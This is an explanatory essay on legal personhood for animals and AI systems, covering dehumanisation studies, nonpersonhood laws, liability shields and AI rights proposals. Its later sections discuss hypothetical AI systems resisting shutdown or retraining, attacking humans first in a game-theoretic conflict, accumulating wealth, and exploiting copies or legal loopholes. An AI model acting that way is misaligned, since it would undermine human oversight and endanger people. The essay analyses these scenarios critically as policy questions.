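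A later study looked for the same connection in children. According to Faunalytics' *Explaining Dehumanization Among Children*, white children attributed fewer "uniquely human" characteristics to Black children than to white ones. Parents' belief in human superiority strongly predicted their children's racism, and a video about similarities between humans and animals moderated the children's attitudes. The result about parents is a correlation, and parents who believe in human superiority may also teach their children racist views directly. The video result is better evidence of causation, although a change of attitude just after a video may not last.

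A more recent experiment did not find the benefit the model predicts. In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (2024), psychologists described animals as having humanlike mental states, but this did not make children or adults less likely to openly liken a group of people to animals, which is called *blatant* dehumanisation. Costello and Hodson had measured something subtler, the human qualities people attribute to a group, so the two results could both be correct. But people who openly call members of a minority animals are presumably the most likely to support taking away its rights, and the experiment did not change such views.

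Psychologists also dispute what the subtler measure shows. Most of the human qualities in these studies are desirable, such as being rational or polite, so people who merely dislike immigrants will attribute fewer of these qualities to them. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, added undesirable human traits, such as being corrupt or jealous. People attributed more of those to groups they disliked, which suggests that they saw the groups as bad rather than as less human. *Dehumanization after all* defends the older view, citing research in which people attributed fewer human traits of both kinds to outsiders. If Enock and her colleagues are right, the experiments on immigrants may have measured how much participants liked immigrants, which would be weaker support for a link between the status of animals and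 the status of people.

Larger surveys find that concern for animals and concern for disadvantaged people go together. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* reports two studies, the second with 1,566 Dutch participants. People who were more prejudiced against human groups also tended to show less concern for animal welfare in their attitudes to meat and their behaviour. Most of these associations remained after controlling for factors such as gender, education, religiosity and politics. In 2019, Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino found that supporters of animal rights in the United States were also more likely to support disadvantaged human groups.

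These correlations count against the idea that people who care about animals must care less about humans, but they do not show that caring about animals makes people care more about humans. A third trait, *social dominance orientation*, may explain both attitudes. It is a preference for some groups to rank above others, and people who score high on it tend to be more prejudiced against human groups and against animals. If that trait explains the pattern, a campaign that persuaded voters to protect pigs might leave their views on immigrants unchanged.

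The experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different texts or videos, but they study how people think about animals, not what legal status animals have. A court could give elephants a right to liberty without persuading anyone that elephants resemble humans. A short experiment also can't test Richard Cupp's fear that judges who tie personhood to intelligence will, over several generations, change how society sees disabled people. So far, the evidence neither supports this fear nor rules it out.

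### Does calling animals nonpersons lead to violence?

Matthew Liebman makes almost the opposite prediction. He argues that laws like Idaho's and Utah's define human beings by casting out what is animal, natural, material or artificial, although human beings are all of these. He calls this *abjection*, a term from the psychoanalytic theorist Julia Kristeva. In his view, it makes nonhumans seem expendable, and so it "justifies, enables, and normalizes acts of violence against them". He thinks the violence then spreads to human beings. He quotes the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought that people who commit atrocities reassure themselves that the victim is "only an animal".

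The claim that a nonpersonhood law *justifies* violence is about how people reason, and Liebman has some evidence for it. The agriculture industry suggested Idaho's law to Nichols, and Walt Brooks mentioned dairy cows when he argued for Utah's law. But farmers slaughtered cattle in both states long before the laws passed. An industry that asks for a law may only want to protect what it already does, so its support doesn't show that the law increased the killing.

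To show that the laws *enable* violence, researchers would need to find out what changed after they passed. They could compare cruelty complaints in Idaho before and after July 2022 with complaints in neighbouring states that have no such law. Suppose complaints rose from 40 to 50 per 100,000 people in Idaho and from 40 to 48 in the other states. Most of Idaho's increase would probably have another cause, with the law explaining at most about 2 of the 10 additional complaints. Even that would be uncertain, because complaints also rise when people become more willing to report cruelty. A survey experiment could test attitudes more directly by telling a random half of the participants that their state had declared animals nonpersons, then asking everyone how severely courts should punish cruelty.

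Liebman argues from theory and examples and offers no such evidence for Idaho or Utah. A large effect would be surprising, because animals in both states were not legal persons before the laws took effect, and the cruelty statutes stayed in force. Utah's law has also existed only since May 2024, which leaves little time for attitudes to change.

The laws might instead do harm by preventing future protection. If a Utah judge would otherwise have freed a badly confined elephant, the ban is partly responsible for the elephant's continued confinement. This effect doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. It is probably small for now, since courts in New York and Colorado refused to free elephants even though no such ban applied, but it could grow if judges elsewhere become more sympathetic.

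Liebman's claim about violence against humans is harder to separate from existing prejudice. He cites reports of politicians calling migrants "animals". People used that insult long before any state passed a nonpersonhood law, and making elephants legal persons would not obviously stop them. Liebman concedes that some opponents of animal personhood, including Cupp, want animals to have moral consideration and strong welfare laws, but he argues that their position still risks rationalising industrial farming. It may, but weak protections for farm animals contribute to that risk at least as much as the word "nonperson" does.

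### When the robot has to pay

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. Critics replied that this would protect manufacturers. Suppose a delivery company makes each of its robots a legal person and gives each one $5,000. One robot then injures a cyclist, whose medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist gets $5,000, and the company keeps its profits.

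Legal personhood has already let the creators of an organisation avoid its debts. In the 1980s a group of governments used the International Tin Council, a legal person they had created, to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and its creditors sued the governments. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the governments owed nothing, because the creditors had made their contracts with the Council. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and make its owners pay, but the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that this, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". A judge dealing with a new kind of legal person would have even less precedent to follow.

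Representative Cody Maynard gave accountability as his reason for Oklahoma's bill, telling SAN that if AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed that if a program were a person, its builders might argue that they were not responsible for what it did.

But an employee is also a legal person, and her employer must normally pay for harm she carelessly causes at work. So whether the robot's maker escapes liability depends on the rule about who pays as well as on whether the robot is a person. Forrest makes much the same point about parent companies, whose liability for a subsidiary depends partly on whether the two kept their affairs properly separate. Legislators could make the delivery company and the robot jointly liable, so that the cyclist could collect the full $200,000 from the company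 however little the robot had in its account. They could also require insurance in case the company went bankrupt.

With joint liability, the robot's personhood wouldn't reduce what the cyclist can collect, but it might make joint liability harder to keep in law. A company could tell legislators that it is unfair to make it pay for another person's wrongdoing, an argument it cannot make about an ordinary product. This is a reason to hesitate before giving machines legal responsibility.

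Terjesen and Ryall think AI persons would be more dangerous than ordinary companies. A court can question a company's directors and executives under oath and, for some offences, send them to prison. But software could own a company that owns another company, and so on, so that a victim who traced the owners would find no human being. This difference is real, though someone must still have set up the first company. If a system ever operated without anyone controlling it, refusing to call it a person would not give its victims a human being to sue.

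Ohio's House Bill 469, which Terjesen and Ryall praise, shows that personhood and liability are separate questions. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for Ohio's legislature, describes the bill as introduced. One section denies AI systems personhood. Other sections provide that an AI system cannot bear liability, that its user or owner is responsible for harm it causes, and that its developer may be liable if a defect caused the harm. An owner or developer also cannot reduce its liability merely by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Ohio could pass all the rules about owners and developers without the section on personhood.

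The bill also leaves room for the kind of liability shield its supporters fear. A victim can sue a parent company only if she proves that someone deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay damages, that the companies' structure misrepresented or hid who was liable, or that the parent controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to protect itself. These limits may be sensible, but if a subsidiary honestly ran out of money, an injured cyclist could still get nothing, even though no one had treated its robots as persons.

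Companies can also try to use a single right to avoid accountability. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that free speech defences are appearing in American lawsuits over AI, and says they imply "something very close to AI personhood". They might not, because a company can claim that a chatbot's words are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to hear them, and neither claim treats the chatbot as a person. A legislature worried about these defences would need a rule about companies' responsibility for their chatbots' output, which a ban on AI personhood would not provide.

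Protecting a being also doesn't make it liable for anything. The law has long protected dogs from cruelty, and owners still pay when their dogs bite. A rule against making an AI system suffer would likewise leave its developer responsible for the damage the system caused. The danger of a liability shield is therefore a reason not to give AI systems legal duties of their own, or not to let those duties replace their makers', but it isn't a reason not to protect them. Nadia Banteka, a legal scholar who takes this danger seriously, accordingly rejects an "on-off binary switch" for AI personhood. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* quotes a passage in which she says AI personhood should develop as a bundle.

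### Giving AI systems something to lose

Some scholars think that accountability is a reason for giving AI systems rights. An autonomous agent built from several developers' parts might cause harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, leaving no person clearly at fault. AI Frontiers argues that if such an agent had goals, it would need money and computing power to pursue them, and courts could then punish it by taking these away. This could work even if the agent weren't conscious, as long as it changed its behaviour to avoid the loss.

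Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, go further, arguing that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue because these rights would make humans safer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* begins with a conflict between humans and powerful AI systems with different goals. Humans can shut the systems down or retrain them, and the systems may be able to resist. If neither side can rely on the other's promises, each has a reason to attack first.

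An example with invented numbers shows how trade might help. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same from its own point of view.

| | Both keep the peace | It attacks first | The other side attacks first | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| With trade | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace. If they can make enforceable contracts, peace becomes worth 7 to each, because each can buy what the other produces, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein think that many small, ordinary transactions could build this kind of relationship, and that a right not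 to be mistreated would help less, because it gives the two sides nothing to exchange.

The example also shows the argument's limits. Even with trade, each side does better to attack if it expects an attack, so contracts keep the peace only when both sides expect peace. And if a system became so capable that attacking was worth 10, trade worth 7 would no longer restrain it, and the property it had earned might help it win. AI Frontiers lists the accumulation of wealth by AI systems among the risks of personhood, but adds that a powerful enough system might gain wealth without any legal status.

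The argument also assumes that an AI system has lasting goals, can keep its property and can respond to punishment. A developer might retrain a system that responded badly, which would make fines unnecessary. AI Frontiers calls the overall effect of personhood on AI behaviour "unclear". It suggests that a company run by AI agents could provide some evidence, since the company would already be a legal person. Ohio's bill would prevent that experiment in the state, because it bars AI systems from serving as company directors or officers.

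If Salib and Goldstein are right, AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and go to court, which are roughly the rights companies have. Their argument does not depend on moral status, and it gives no reason to let an AI system vote or marry.

### A million copies of one voter

If AI systems could vote, a company could swamp an election with copies of one system. This danger comes from the right to vote rather than from personhood, because a state could treat an AI system as a person in contract law and still limit voting to human citizens.

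Copying affects other rights in different ways. If an AI system with $10,000 makes a thousand copies of itself, the copies still have only $10,000 between them, although they could do a thousand times as much work if someone paid for the computing power. Rules that give every person the same allowance are easier to exploit by copying. If the law let each person donate $1,000 to a candidate, the owner of a thousand AI persons could give $1 million through them. Legislators could respond by counting all copies under one owner's control as a single donor, much as tax rules often treat a group of companies as one.

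Protecting copies from suffering gives their owner no additional power, even if he has a thousand of them. He would just have to treat more systems decently, which might discourage him from making so many. If the copies were sentient and legislators added up welfare, their combined interests could still outweigh a human being's, whether or not the copies were legal persons.

| Fear | What would cause it | Would a ban on nonhuman personhood prevent it? | A narrower response |
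|---|---|---|---|
| Some human beings lose status | A rule giving some humans fewer basic rights | No | Guarantee basic rights to every human being |
| A maker escapes liability | A rule that only the AI system must pay | Partly, because companies can still use poorly funded subsidiaries | Joint liability and compulsory insurance |
| One owner controls many voters | A right to vote for AI systems | Yes | Limit voting to human citizens |
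| AI systems accumulate wealth | Rights to own property and trade | Partly, because a system may control assets in a human's name | Limits on what AI systems may own |
| Nonhumans gain rights that nobody intended | A general status that brings in every rule about "persons" | Yes | Grant rights one at a time, by name |

Only the last of these fears is about personhood itself. If a legislature declared AI systems persons without saying for what purposes, every statute that mentions "persons" might apply to them, including the rule about donations. Lawyers would find uses for the status that its drafters never considered. New Zealand reduced this risk for the Whanganui River by specifying how the river's status works under other statutes. Because machines may be able to look for loopholes themselves, legislators who created a status for them would need to be at least as careful.
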